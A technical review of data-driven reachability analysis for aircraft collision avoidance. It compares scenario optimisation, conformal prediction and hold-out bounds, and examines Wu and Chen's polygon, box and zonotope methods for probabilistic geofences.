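Scenario optimisation gives a guarantee without a separate test, because it uses the same samples to choose the set and to bound its miss probability. Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, apply it to reachable sets. They simulate or record many trajectories and find the smallest shape of a given kind that contains all the sampled states. *DaDRA* (2021), a software library for this task, writes the problem as

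minimise −log det A, subject to ‖A rᵢ − b‖ ≤ 1 for every sampled state rᵢ.

With the Euclidean norm, the set of x with ‖Ax − b‖ ≤ 1 is an ellipsoid. Its volume is proportional to 1/det A, so the minimisation makes it as small as the samples allow.

A guarantee is possible because only a few samples determine the estimated set. In one dimension, the smallest interval containing N samples depends only on the lowest and highest. A new sample falls outside this interval only if it is lower or higher than all the others. Among N + 1 independent samples, the new one is equally likely to have any rank, so it falls outside with an average probability of 2/(N + 1).

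For a convex problem with d adjustable numbers, at most d samples determine the solution. The miss probability is then at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

An interval has two adjustable numbers, so at ε = 5% and β = 0.1% it needs 181 samples. An ellipsoid for a system with six state variables has 27 adjustable numbers and needs about 900 samples. An ellipsoid whose axes must align with the coordinate axes has only 12 and needs about 500. This agrees with Devonport and Arcak's finding that the number of samples grows quadratically with the number of state variables for general shapes, but only linearly for aligned ones.

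More flexible shapes can require far more samples. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (2021) describes the reachable set with a polynomial, which can follow a curved or nonconvex region. For a quadrotor model with six state variables, the method needed 2,009,600 samples. Estimating only horizontal position and altitude required 32,292.

When the fitting problem isn't convex, the number of samples that determine the set isn't known in advance. One remedy, called wait-and-judge, is to fit the set first and then count those samples, which requires removing each sample in turn and refitting the set.

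Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, compared this approach with a hold-out test on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. Both methods had 3,000 samples and β = 10⁻⁹. Wait-and-judge used all of them to fit the set, took about five and a half hours and gave ε = 5.1%. The hold-out method took less than a minute, and its result depended on how the samples were divided:

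| Samples for fitting | Samples for testing | Bound on miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,990 | 76.5% |
| 100 | 2,900 | 12.0% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.9% |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 2.6% |
| 2,900 | 100 | 18.7% |
| 2,990 | 10 | 87.4% |

With only ten samples for fitting, the set is too small and its true miss rate is high. With 100 samples for testing, the set may be excellent, but the bound can't fall below 18.7% at this β, even if there are no misses. A balanced division avoids both problems. Fresh simulations are easy to generate in this experiment, but recordings of real departures may be too scarce to divide.

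### Sizing a set from past errors

Split conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to decide how large a set to draw around its prediction. Suppose a model predicts where a departing aircraft will be in ten seconds. The engineer takes 199 departures that were not used to build the model, called calibration cases, and records the distance between the predicted and actual positions in each, called the score.

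For 95% coverage, the engineer takes the 190th smallest score. If this is 120 metres, the set for the next aircraft is a disc with a radius of 120 metres around its predicted position. In general, with n calibration cases and a confidence level α, the engineer takes the score with rank (n + 1)α, rounded up. Here n = 199, so the rank is 200 × 0.95 = 190.

If the next departure comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 200 scores. The chance that it is among the lowest 190 is 190/200, or 95%. This holds regardless of the model's accuracy or the shape of the error distribution, but a poor model needs a larger disc. With fewer than 19 calibration cases, the required rank is higher than the number of cases, so no finite radius can guarantee 95% coverage.

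The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, but an airport uses only one. With 199 cases, the actual coverage is below 95% about 46% of the time, though usually not by much. To be 95% confident that this disc covers at least 95% of departures, the engineer should use the 195th smallest score instead. The higher rank plays the same role as β in the hold-out method and comes from the same binomial formula.

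The coverage is also an average over situations. Suppose 90% of departures take place in calm weather and 10% in storms. If the disc contains 99% of the calm departures and 59% of the stormy ones, its overall coverage is the guaranteed 95%, but a drone flying in a storm has only 59% coverage. Collecting more calibration cases in the same proportions does not fix this, since the average is already correct.

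An engineer can calibrate separately for calm and stormy weather. But at 95% coverage and 95% confidence, each group needs at least 59 cases, and dividing the groups further by aircraft type, route and wind direction soon leaves too few cases in each. No division guarantees coverage in every individual situation, because the engineer may not know which differences matter.

### Comparing the three methods

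*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares all three methods on the Duffing oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables and chaotic motion. The paper fits an ellipsoid to 1,500 samples by scenario optimisation, with β set to 10⁻⁹.

The first experiment compared the hold-out method with conformal prediction over 50 trials. With 1,500 test samples, the average upper bound on the miss probability was 2.26% for the hold-out method and 2.80% for conformal prediction. With 15,000 samples, the bounds were 0.73% and 0.84%. The sets had almost the same volume, so the difference in the bounds comes from the statistical methods.

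In conformal prediction, the engineer has to choose the error rate before seeing the calibration data. In this experiment, the rate came instead from the number of misses in the hold-out test. To make that valid, Dietrich and colleagues required the guarantee to hold for every possible number of misses at once, which divides β by the number of samples plus one. An engineer who fixes the rate in advance doesn't need to divide β.

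Another experiment used conformal prediction and scenario optimisation to shrink the ellipsoid to a target miss rate of 5%. With 72,347 samples, the two methods produced nearly identical sets. With 1,047 samples, the ellipsoid started with a volume of about 19.5. Scenario optimisation discarded six samples and reduced the volume by 0.2, while conformal prediction reduced it by 3.2. The original ellipsoid's miss rate was well below 5%, so conformal prediction had room to shrink it and used most of the permitted misses. Scenario optimisation left a margin in case the sample was unrepresentative.

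Dietrich and colleagues recommend the hold-out method for checking an existing set and scenario optimisation for fitting one, and consider conformal prediction most useful for correcting a poor set. Their advice seems reasonable for simulated data, but a two-variable oscillator is a limited basis for choosing a method for aircraft. Most importantly, all three methods assume that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as future cases. If this assumption is false, a bound of 0.73% is no more trustworthy than one of 0.84%.

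### Convex hulls without random sampling

Engineers would prefer a set with no misses, but data alone can't provide one. Even if they know how quickly a flight's result can change with its starting state, a small region of dangerous starting states may lie between the samples. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) show how wide such a region can be. In a six-dimensional ball, a smaller ball with 1% of the volume has 46% of the radius, so a flight that starts at its centre can end far outside the estimated set. To limit how far outside it can end to a tenth of the largest possible value, an engineer would need about a million samples with six variables and ten billion with ten.

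A model of the dynamics can replace most of these samples. Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets*, study systems of the form

ẋ = f(t, x) + g(t, x) w,

where the disturbance w can vary freely over time within a bounded set W. There are infinitely many possible disturbance histories. However, the convex hull of the reachable set depends only on its extreme points, and each of these requires a disturbance that pushes the system as far as possible in some direction.

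Their method follows the state x together with a direction p, which starts as a unit vector d and changes according to

ṗ = −(∇f + ∇g w)ᵀ p.

At every moment, w is the point of W that lies furthest in the direction gᵀp. If the starting state is uncertain, x begins at the point of the starting set that lies furthest in the direction d. Each d therefore gives exactly one trajectory. Lew and colleagues prove that the convex hull of the endpoints for all d equals the convex hull of the reachable set. With n state variables, the search covers an (n − 1)-dimensional sphere of directions instead of all disturbance histories.

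Suppose wind can carry a drifting balloon at up to 5 metres per second in any horizontal direction. After ten seconds, its reachable set is a disc with a radius of 50 metres. Here p never changes, and each direction d gives the point on the edge of the disc that the balloon reaches if the wind always blows that way.

Eight evenly spaced directions give an octagon inside the disc, with a largest error of 3.8 metres. Sixteen directions reduce the error to just under 1 metre. Halving the spacing divides the error by about four, and Lew and colleagues prove a bound of this kind in general. If every direction is within a distance δ of one that the engineer has tried, the error is at most

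((L + H)/2) δ²,

where L limits how fast the endpoint changes with d, and H limits how fast its derivative changes. The hull of finitely many endpoints is an inner approximation, so the engineer has to enlarge it by this error to obtain an outer one.

Random sampling performs badly on the same problem. If the balloon's wind takes a new random value from the disc every second, the gusts largely cancel out. About 99% of the simulated balloons end within 24 metres of the start, and almost none come near 50. A set with a radius of 24 metres would pass a hold-out test at ε = 5%. That result would be correct for winds that vary randomly in this way, but a steady wind of 5 metres per second would carry the balloon out of the set.

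Lew and colleagues found the same effect for a system with a neural network controller. With the same amount of computation, their estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than the convex hull of randomly disturbed trajectories. They also used the method, with 50 directions, in a simulated spacecraft controller, which stayed within its limits on rotation and control effort in all 100 runs.

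The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The dynamics must be smooth.
- There must be as many independent disturbances as state variables, so that g is an invertible matrix.
- W must be bounded and convex, with a smooth, curved border, like that of an ellipsoid.
- The starting set must be a single point or have the same kind of shape as W.

Lew and colleagues relax the conditions on the shapes by replacing a box-shaped W or starting set with a smooth shape just inside or just outside it. A collision check needs the outer shape, because its hull contains every reachable state, while the inner shape's hull can miss some. If some state variables have no disturbance of their own, as when wind changes an aircraft's velocity but not directly its position, they add a very small artificial one, which can only enlarge the hull. The method still requires a bounded disturbance, so it can't handle Gaussian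 wind unless the extremes are cut off. The number of directions also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Finally, the error bound is a guarantee only if L and H are known limits rather than estimates.

### From one moment to a whole flight

A 95% set covers only one moment, and a drone passing another aircraft may need twenty such sets in a row. By the union bound, the probability that the other aircraft is outside at least one set is at most the sum of the twenty individual miss probabilities. That sum is 20 × 5%, or 100%, so the sets provide no guarantee for the whole encounter.

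This worst case is possible. If a different 5% of the aircraft leave their sets at each of the twenty steps, every aircraft leaves a set exactly once. If the misses were independent across steps, 36% of the aircraft would stay inside all twenty sets. If the same few aircraft caused all the misses, 95% would. Coverage at each step is 95% in all three cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

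To guarantee 95% coverage overall by the union bound, the engineer has to divide the permitted 5% chance of a miss among the 20 steps, or 0.25% each. Every set then needs 99.75% coverage, which takes much more data. A hold-out test would need nearly 4,000 flights without a miss at any step to establish this with an overall confidence of 99.9%.

We need far fewer flights if we treat each flight as one sample and count it as a miss when the aircraft leaves any of the sets at any step. The original calculation then applies to entire flights, and 135 flights without a miss are enough. Dietrich and colleagues (2025) tested a reachable tube for a simple linear system this way. Of 1,500 test trajectories, 138 left the tube at some moment, which gave an upper bound of 14.4% on the probability of leaving it at any time.

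Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, apply the same idea to conformal prediction. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a linear model to training trajectories, and use it to predict each calibration trajectory from its starting state and control inputs.
2. Divide the prediction error at each time step by the typical error at that step, so that later steps, where errors are larger, don't dominate.
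3. Take the largest scaled error in the whole trajectory as its only score.
4. Choose a threshold q from the sorted scores, then enlarge the model's predicted set at every step by q times the typical error at that step.

A trajectory whose score is at most q stays within the enlarged sets at all steps. One threshold therefore covers the entire trajectory, and the number of calibration trajectories needed does not depend on trajectory length. Fifty-nine are enough for 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

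Huang and colleagues tested this on a simulated linear system with five state variables. With 100 calibration trajectories, q is the second-largest score. They repeated the calibration 1,000 times, and in 3.7% of the repetitions, fewer than 95% of new trajectories had a score of at most q. When they replaced q with the usual conformal threshold, which is correct only on average, this happened in 44.2% of the repetitions. Using q instead of the usual threshold made the final set 27% larger by volume, but only 3% larger with 5,000 calibration trajectories.

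The researchers also examined what happens when the aircraft's controller changes after calibration. They compared their method with a simpler one that puts a box around the states instead of around the prediction errors. In conditions like those of the calibration data, the boxes around the states contained 97.7% of trajectories. The researchers then started every trajectory at a corner of the permitted starting set and held the control input at one of its limits. These trajectories were all within the limits assumed for the calibration, but the boxes around the states contained only 11.3% of them, while the sets built from prediction errors still contained essentially all of them.

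Changing the controller strongly affects the states but not the random noise that causes most of the prediction error. However, the final set had about six times the volume of the box. The formal guarantee for a new controller also requires a known limit on the model's error, which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. The test used a linear system over five time steps, so the method may do worse on aircraft with strongly nonlinear dynamics.

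### Checking a safe set computed by a neural network

The same statistics can check an aircraft's own safe set when the system has too many state variables for a grid. DeepReach, a toolbox by Bansal and Tomlin, trains a neural network to compute the value function V, the best achievable margin, from a state and a time. The training picks random states and times, measures how far the network's output is from satisfying the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, without an expert to imitate. The trained network defines a neural reachable tube, the states from which a collision is unavoidable according to the network, and a controller that steers away from the tube.

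The network can be wrong anywhere, so *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) tests it by simulation. Lin and Bansal draw random states from the region that the network classifies as safe, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the collisions. The hold-out formula then bounds the unsafe share of the region.

The main example has nine state variables and models three vehicles that move at constant speed and avoid each other by steering. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 sampled states led to a collision, so with 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the region is safe.

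An earlier version of the method accepted only regions without a single unsafe sample. Allowing some unsafe samples reduced the share of the region guaranteed to be safe from 99.999% to 99.974%, but increased the certified region's volume by about 45%. Testing 1,000 candidate regions on the same samples can multiply β, the risk that the guarantee is wrong, by up to 1,000, because each test is another chance for a region to pass by luck. Lin and Bansal set β to 10⁻¹⁶ for this comparison, so the risk would remain negligible.

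They derive their bound from both scenario optimisation and conformal prediction. In a 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues object to the conformal derivation because it sets the error rate from the observed number of unsafe samples. The objection is correct, but the bound still holds because the same formula follows directly from the hold-out argument for a fixed region.

An inaccurate network can make it impossible to certify any region as safe. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding two forbidden zones, Lin and Bansal could not find any region that was at least 99.99% safe. They then trained the network further on the outcomes of simulated landings, with extra weight on states that it had wrongly classified as safe, and found a sizeable region that met the threshold.

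The percentage applies to states drawn at random from the region, but an aircraft does not encounter states at random. A safety filter relies on the network mainly near the edge of the safe set. If the network's errors are concentrated there, as seems likely, the aircraft will encounter them far more often than 0.02% of the time. The simulations also included no wind or other disturbance.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrate twice to address the mismatch between sampled and visited states. They first measure how much a learned V overestimates the margin its backup controller achieves, and use conformal prediction to choose an amount to subtract from V. The filter switches to the backup controller when the reduced value for the next state is zero or less. Subtracting this amount makes the filter switch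 earlier, which changes the states the system visits, so the calibration data no longer match them exactly.

They therefore run the finished system from new random starting states, record the smallest margin in each run, and calibrate again on these margins. This second guarantee covers whole trajectories of the system as it will operate. It still requires the starting states in operation to have the same distribution as those in the test.

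### When future flights differ from the data

An airport may change its departure routes, or a new type of aircraft may climb more steeply than those in the recordings. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) gives a bound that remains valid when the distribution of trajectories shifts by a limited amount. The Wasserstein distance μ measures this shift as the smallest average distance one would have to move the old trajectories to turn their distribution into the new one.

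Their method surrounds every recorded trajectory with a margin of radius R and fits convex sets to the widened trajectories by scenario optimisation. A penalty setting determines how readily the fit may leave out unusual trajectories to keep the sets small. The method then gives a bound ε on the probability that a new trajectory from the old distribution comes close enough to the edge for a shift of up to R to take it outside. If the distribution shifts by at most μ, the probability that a trajectory leaves any of the sets during the whole period is at most

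ε + μ/R.

To see why, imagine moving each old trajectory to its new position. It can end up outside the sets only if it was already within R of leaving them or moved by more than R. The probability that it was already that close is at most ε. Since the average movement is at most μ, at most a fraction μ/R of the trajectories can have moved by more than R.

Suppose ε is 1%, the margin R is 100 metres, and a new climb procedure moves departures by an average distance μ of 4 metres. The bound rises from 1% to 5%. If a new route moves them by 2 kilometres, μ/R is 20, and the bound is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A larger R would lower μ/R, but it would also enlarge the sets and leave less airspace for the drone.

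Pantazis and Chong tested the bound on a simulated system with two state variables over 25 time steps. They fitted the sets to 1,000 trajectories and tested them on 3,000 from a distribution with slightly different averages and about 5% more spread. The share of trajectories that left the sets was below the bound in every case. The shift was mild, and they could calculate a limit on μ because they had chosen both distributions. At a real airport, an engineer would have to estimate μ from flights recorded after the change, and would have to assume a value until there were enough of those flights.

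## Fitting a small convex polygon around an aircraft's likely positions

The statistical methods above can check a set of any shape, but a planner works best with a small region that has few sides, and it needs a new one for every time step. Wu and colleagues first use recorded positions to estimate where the aircraft is likely to be, which usually gives an irregular region. They then search for the smallest convex polygon with a chosen number of sides that contains the aircraft with the required probability.

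### Estimating the density

The first stage starts with M recorded positions x₁, …, x_M of the aircraft at one moment. A kernel density estimate (KDE) places a small bump K on each of them and averages the bumps:

f(x) = (1/M) Σ K(x − xₖ).

Wu and colleagues use a two-dimensional Gaussian bump, whose width matters more than its exact shape. Narrow bumps leave a spike at each recorded position, and wide ones spread probability over places the aircraft never goes.

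Calculating this sum directly is slow. With 10,000 positions and a grid of 128 by 128 points, it takes about 164 million bump values. Linear binning makes the calculation simpler by dividing each recorded position among the four grid points around it, with larger shares for closer points. If a position is 30% of the way across a grid cell and 20% of the way up, the lower left corner receives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of it, the lower right 0.24, the upper left 0.14 and the upper right 0.06. Adding up these shares gives a count c for each grid point, and the bumps now sit only on grid points:

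f(gᵢⱼ) = (1/M) Σ K(gᵢⱼ − gᵤᵥ) cᵤᵥ, summed over all grid points gᵤᵥ.

On an evenly spaced grid, K depends only on the offset between two points, so the sum is a convolution. A fast Fourier transform reduces the convolution to one multiplication per frequency, and the inverse transform returns the density at every grid point.

The region should contain the densest grid points that together hold the probability α, so that no smaller set of grid points holds the same share. A bisection search finds the density level at the region's edge. It starts halfway between the lowest and highest density and computes the share of the total density held by grid points at or above that level. If the share is more than α, the level is raised, and if it is less, the level is lowered. For 1,000 to 10,000 positions on the 128 by 128 grid, computing the density and running the search together take less than 0.01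 seconds.

Wu and Chen (2022), in *Online Evaluation for Chance-Constrained Geofences under Data-Driven Uncertainties*, tried a confidence level of 99.9999%, which they describe as the minimum for aviation, with 10,000 recorded positions. The region contained all 10,000 and took up 63.7% of the grid, compared with 26.0% at the 95% level. But at 99.9999%, only one position in a million should fall outside, and 10,000 recordings provide almost no information about such rare events, so the edge of the region depends mainly on the shape of the bumps. To confirm this level with 99.9% confidence, a hold-out test would need about 6.9 million new positions, all inside the region.

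### The search for the smallest polygon

The second stage uses the densities as weights wᵢⱼ, scaled so that they add up to 1. The polygon surrounds the densest grid point (x̄, ȳ), and each of its n sides is a line with two unknown coefficients. A position is on the inner side of line k if

aₖ(x − x̄) + bₖ(y − ȳ) ≤ 1.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0, for example, this allows positions up to 20 metres to the right of the densest point. Each grid point also has a variable zᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the point is inside the polygon and 0 otherwise. The task is then to

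minimise Σ zᵢⱼ, subject to Σ wᵢⱼ zᵢⱼ ≥ α.

The optimiser looks for the polygon that contains the fewest grid points but still holds the required share of the weight.

Further constraints connect the lines to the variables zᵢⱼ. Each grid point has a switch ℓᵢⱼₖ for every line, which is 1 if the point is on the inner side. The constraint

aₖ(xᵢ − x̄) + bₖ(yⱼ − ȳ) − 1 ≤ B(1 − ℓᵢⱼₖ),

where B is a large constant, forces the point onto the inner side when the switch is 1 and has no effect when it is 0. A mirrored constraint handles the outer side, and two more make zᵢⱼ equal to 1 only if all n switches are 1.

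The lines must also form a closed polygon with exactly n sides. Four arbitrary lines might leave a gap, or one of them might pass so far outside that the other three form a triangle. Wu and colleagues rule this out with two conditions. Consecutive lines have to satisfy

aₖbₖ₊₁ − bₖaₖ₊₁ > 0,

which means that each side turns anticlockwise from the previous one by less than 180 degrees. In addition, each corner has to be strictly on the inner side of every line that does not pass through it. They prove that these conditions are sufficient.

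Both conditions multiply unknown coefficients together, and the switches can only be 0 or 1, so this is a mixed-integer nonlinear program, which can take very long to solve. A grid of 20 by 20 points and a polygon with four sides require 2,000 0-or-1 variables, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, took 70.5 seconds to solve the main example. A grid of 40 by 40 points requires 8,000 such variables, and Gurobi took 39 minutes.

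### A faster search on fewer points

To save time, Wu and colleagues run the same search on a random sample of the grid points, with denser points more likely to be chosen. For the main example, they sample 70 of the 400 points. Their weights add up to less than 1, so the method adds the same amount to each weight to bring the total to 1. The search then takes 0.8 seconds.

The polygon now has to hold 90% of the adjusted weights on 70 points, which is not quite the same as 90% of the estimated density. The polygon also changes from run to run. Wu and colleagues compared ten runs with the exact solver's polygon, using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of the two polygons' combined area that only one of them covers. With 50 selected points, the average distance was 0.28. For two polygons of equal area, that means about a sixth of each lies outside the other. With 90 points, the average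 distance fell to 0.12, but the average time rose from 0.09 to 3.1 seconds.

In the main example, which predicts a position one second ahead, the faster search takes 0.8 seconds on a 16-core desktop computer. The paper nevertheless describes the search as suitable for real-time use. A drone that needs twenty such regions for each nearby aircraft would wait 16 seconds per aircraft. Because the search takes this long, Xiang and Chen later trained a neural network to produce the polygons.

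### The price of convexity

In the main example, a vehicle holds its speed and heading for one second. Its speed follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 190 kilometres per hour and a standard deviation of 5, cut off at 165 and 220. Its heading has a mean of 10 degrees and a standard deviation of 30, cut off at −50 and 70. From a known starting point, the vehicle can reach a sector of a ring with an inner radius of 45.8 metres, an outer radius of 61.1 metres and an angle of 120 degrees. The area of this reachable set is

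½ × (2π/3) × (61.1² − 45.8²) ≈ 1,711 m².

Wu and colleagues fitted polygons to 1,000 simulated positions at the 90% level, then measured coverage on a much larger set of new positions. They compared the results with those for a bounding box, which encloses the whole 90% region of the density estimate.

| Method | Coverage | Area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-sided polygon, exact solver | 91.5% | 1,827 m² | 70.5 s |
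| Four-sided polygon, selected points | 90.7% | 1,808 m² | 0.801 s |
| Bounding box | 97.9% | 3,235 m² | 0.216 s |

Two other tables in the paper give the first area as 1,872 m², probably because two digits were swapped.

The exact solver's polygon leaves out 8.5% of the positions but is larger than the entire reachable set. This is because a convex region that contains positions near both ends of the fan's curved band must also contain the straight line between them, which crosses an area the vehicle cannot reach.

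Comparing the polygon with the full reachable set understates how much extra area the polygon covers. The speed limits are five and six standard deviations from the mean, so the vehicle almost never comes near the inner or outer edge of the ring. The smallest region that contains 90% of its positions is a curved band about 110 metres long and at most 5.5 metres thick. The band's area is about 470 m², and the four-sided polygon is nearly four times as large.

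Adding sides reduces the polygon's area only slightly. The exact solver found a triangle of 1,836 m² and a pentagon of 1,668 m², but the pentagon took more than five minutes. Extra sides let the polygon follow the outer curve more closely, but no convex polygon can follow the inner curve.

Whether the lost space matters depends on the required separation. In this example, every point in the unreachable area inside the convex hull is within 23 metres of the reachable set, so a drone that has to stay at least 23 metres from the other vehicle could not use that area anyway. But if the vehicle holds its speed and heading for ten seconds, every length is ten times as large, and some points in the area are 229 metres from any position the vehicle can reach. A convex region would then close off much of the airspace behind the vehicle that a drone could otherwise use.

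Another weakness appears at the 99% level, where the exact solver's polygon has an area of 4,351 m², although a rectangle aligned with the average heading can contain every position the vehicle could reach in only 4,043 m². The larger polygon can still be optimal because the solver minimises the number of grid points inside the polygon rather than its area. A corner that extends beyond the edge of the grid adds area but no grid points, so it does not affect the solver's objective.

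### Coverage without a guarantee

In several tests, the exact solver's polygons covered less than the required 90%. The pentagon in the fan-shaped example covered 89.7%, and a triangle in a second example, with two clusters of positions, covered 89.1%. With a grid of only 10 by 10 points, four-sided polygons covered 87.2% in the first example and 82.2% in the second. At 82.2% coverage, the vehicle is outside the polygon in 17.8% of cases, nearly twice the 10% that the engineer allowed.

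All of these polygons satisfy the program's constraints, because the 90% requirement applies to the estimated weights, not the vehicle's true positions. On a coarse grid, each weight represents all the recorded positions in the cells around a grid point. A polygon whose edge passes just beyond that point counts as containing the whole weight, even though many of these positions are outside it. Because the optimiser minimises the polygon's size, it tends to select polygons that benefit from this error.

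A finer grid reduces this problem, but the weights still come from a limited sample. With 1,000 recorded positions, the observed share inside a fixed region typically varies by about one percentage point around a true share of 90%. A polygon chosen to fit one particular sample is likely to do slightly worse on new data. The smoothing in the KDE could in principle help, but its bumps are too narrow in the fan-shaped example. They have a standard deviation of about 0.45 metres, while the points of the 20 by 20 grid are roughly 2 metres apart in one direction and 5 in the other, so the estimated density is little more than a count of nearby positions.

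In the published tests at the 90% level, the polygons found with selected points always reached the target coverage, with margins as small as 0.1 percentage points. This is encouraging, but the method's result varies from run to run, and each table entry gives only one coverage value. An engineer who needs a finite-sample guarantee has to test the finished polygon on new flights.

### Boxes are easier

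A box is easier to fit than a general polygon. *Efficient Box Approximation for Data-Driven Probabilistic Geofencing* (Wu and Chen, 2023) uses boxes to build geofences, boundaries that reserve part of the airspace. Each geofence is a probabilistic reachable set for an aircraft's position. Wu and Chen align their grid with the directions in which the recorded positions spread most and least, so the box can be at an angle to the map.

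The lines and switches of the polygon program are then unnecessary. A single rule makes the selected grid points form a box. If two grid points are inside, every grid point in the rectangle between them must be inside too:

zᵢⱼ + zᵢ′ⱼ′ − zᵤᵥ ≤ 1.

All constraints are now linear, but Gurobi still took 103 seconds on a 20 by 20 grid. Wu and Chen therefore propose a faster method:

1. Start with a box that contains only the densest grid point.
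2. Take the next densest grid point and, if necessary, extend the box to include it.
3. Repeat until the box holds the required weight.

For an example with two clusters of positions, the faster method took 0.02 seconds and gave the same box as Gurobi, with an area of 4,173 m² and 90.5% coverage. On a coarser grid of 10 by 10 points, coverage fell to 85.5% for Gurobi's box and 85.9% for the faster method's. The faster method can't shrink the box after enlarging it, so one dense point far from the rest can make the box larger than the optimum.

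An exact search could also be fast. A 20 by 20 grid has only 210 × 210 = 44,100 possible boxes, and a program that stores running totals of the weights can check them all in a fraction of a second. The 103 seconds resulted from using a general-purpose solver.

Wu and Chen also report that their box is smaller than the 5,380 m² bounding box of the 90% region. But that bounding box covers 95.3% of positions. When they set their method to 95%, it produced a box with 95.4% coverage and an area of 5,485 m², so the bounding box is slightly smaller at nearly equal coverage. The optimised box's main advantage is that its coverage is close to the level the engineer requested.

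The same problem affects the comparison for the fan-shaped example, where the bounding box covers 97.9% of positions and the polygons cover about 91%. *SCORE* (2026), a method for flight in enclosed spaces with poor visibility, makes a fairer comparison by calibrating boxes, convex hulls and its own regions to the same target coverage, so any difference in the result comes from their shape.

### More than two dimensions

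Aircraft also climb and descend, so their regions need at least three dimensions. Wu and Chen (2024), in *Data-driven zonotopic approximation for n-dimensional probabilistic geofencing*, extend the box method to any number of dimensions, n. They build each zonotope from only n line segments, which makes it a tilted box with 2n faces, or six in three dimensions.

Gurobi and a faster method each fitted a box to the position of a simulated free-flying robot after 20 seconds. The robot had 13 state variables and uncertain mass. On a grid with ten points per coordinate, Gurobi needed 916 seconds and the faster method 0.01 seconds. Both found a box of 0.69 m³ that covered 91.1% of positions. A Gaussian ellipsoid covered 93.8% with a volume of 1.04 m³. At the 95% level, the box covered more than the ellipsoid in less volume, with 95.8% coverage and 0.97 m³. In a two-dimensional test, however, a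 Gaussian ellipse covered 93.2% of positions and the box 90.8%, with almost the same area.

Wu and Chen's *Data-driven Polytopic Approximation for n-Dimensional Probabilistic Reachable Set* returns to more general convex shapes, which can cut off corners that a box can't. These shapes have up to 2ⁿ faces, or eight in three dimensions. Wu and Chen fix the signs of each face's coefficients so that every face points in a different combination of directions, for example forwards, left and up. The faces then always enclose a bounded region, and the program no longer contains the products of unknowns that made the polygon search nonlinear.

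For a similar robot at the 95% level, the exact solver took 167.2 seconds and produced a shape with a volume of 1.35 m³ that covered 95.8% of positions. The version with selected grid points took 0.60 seconds, and its shape had a volume of 1.36 m³ and covered 95.9%. A Gaussian ellipsoid took 0.02 seconds, had a volume of 1.38 m³ and covered 95.1%. At the 90% level, the ellipsoid was the smallest of the three and covered 90.1%, while the exact solver's shape covered 89.5%. At 99%, the exact solver's shape was smaller than the ellipsoid but covered only 98.7%. The much simpler Gaussian method may be good enough for a single compact cluster of positions like this one, while the more elaborate search is more useful when the distribution is far from Gaussian.

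All these methods still need a grid, and a grid over the robot's full state would require 10¹³ points at ten per coordinate. The number of faces also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. In six dimensions, the general shape has 64 faces, compared with 12 for the box.

In both papers, Wu and Chen also note that when several aircraft are close together, the method can't match recorded positions to individual aircraft, so it can't fit a separate region to each. In the general-shape paper, they add that the method may also fail if the distribution changes over time.

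Another problem is the 2024 paper's claim that if the drone's own region at level α does not overlap with any other aircraft's region, the probability of a collision is at most 1 − α. This does not follow, because miss probabilities can add up across regions, as they can across time steps. With five other aircraft and a 90% level, the chance that at least one of the six is outside its region can be as high as 60%. Most misses would not lead to a collision, but this can't be shown from the regions alone. To guarantee a limit of 10%, each region would need a level of 98.3%.

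### Several convex pieces

Much of the unreachable area in a convex approximation comes from using a single convex piece. The convex hull of the full fan-shaped set has an area of 3,001 m², of which the vehicle cannot reach 1,290 m². Cutting the fan into three 40-degree sectors and taking the convex hull of each reduces the unreachable area to about 174 m². Together, the three hulls still contain every position the vehicle can reach.

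*FloCOS* (2026) predicts several convex pieces for each surrounding vehicle at each time step, and measures coverage by whether their union contains the space the vehicle actually occupies. If it does, a planner that avoids all the pieces avoids a collision at those time steps, though not necessarily between them. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) compares a union of regions with a single box in a 24-dimensional space, with both calibrated to about 90% coverage. On one set of recorded movements, the union had less than a billionth of the box's volume. A modest difference in width can produce a difference this large, because making a box 2.5 times as wide in each of 24 dimensions multiplies its volume by more than a billion.

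Extra pieces make planning harder. A drone is outside a convex polygon if it is beyond any one of the sides, but the planner must choose which one. If each piece has four sides and the plan has twenty time steps, the planner makes twenty of these choices for each aircraft with one piece and sixty with three. The extra work is worthwhile when departures split into separate routes and the drone needs to fly between them.

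## A neural network that imitates the polygon fitting

Xiang and Chen designed a neural network as a faster replacement for the polygon search of Wu and colleagues. They presented it in *Imitation learning-based convex approximations of probabilistic reachable sets*, at a 2024 conference of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and developed it further in a longer paper. The two versions of the longer paper label the results differently but contain the same numbers, so they count as one set of experiments.

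The network outputs a four-cornered polygon given only 100 positions and a confidence level. It imitates an expert, the search on selected grid points.

### From a list of positions to four corners

The software first rescales each coordinate so that the smallest value in the sample becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

x′ = (x − min)/(max − min).

If the positions run from 700 to 800 metres, for example, 730 metres becomes 0.3. Without this rescaling, obstacles with large coordinates would dominate the training.

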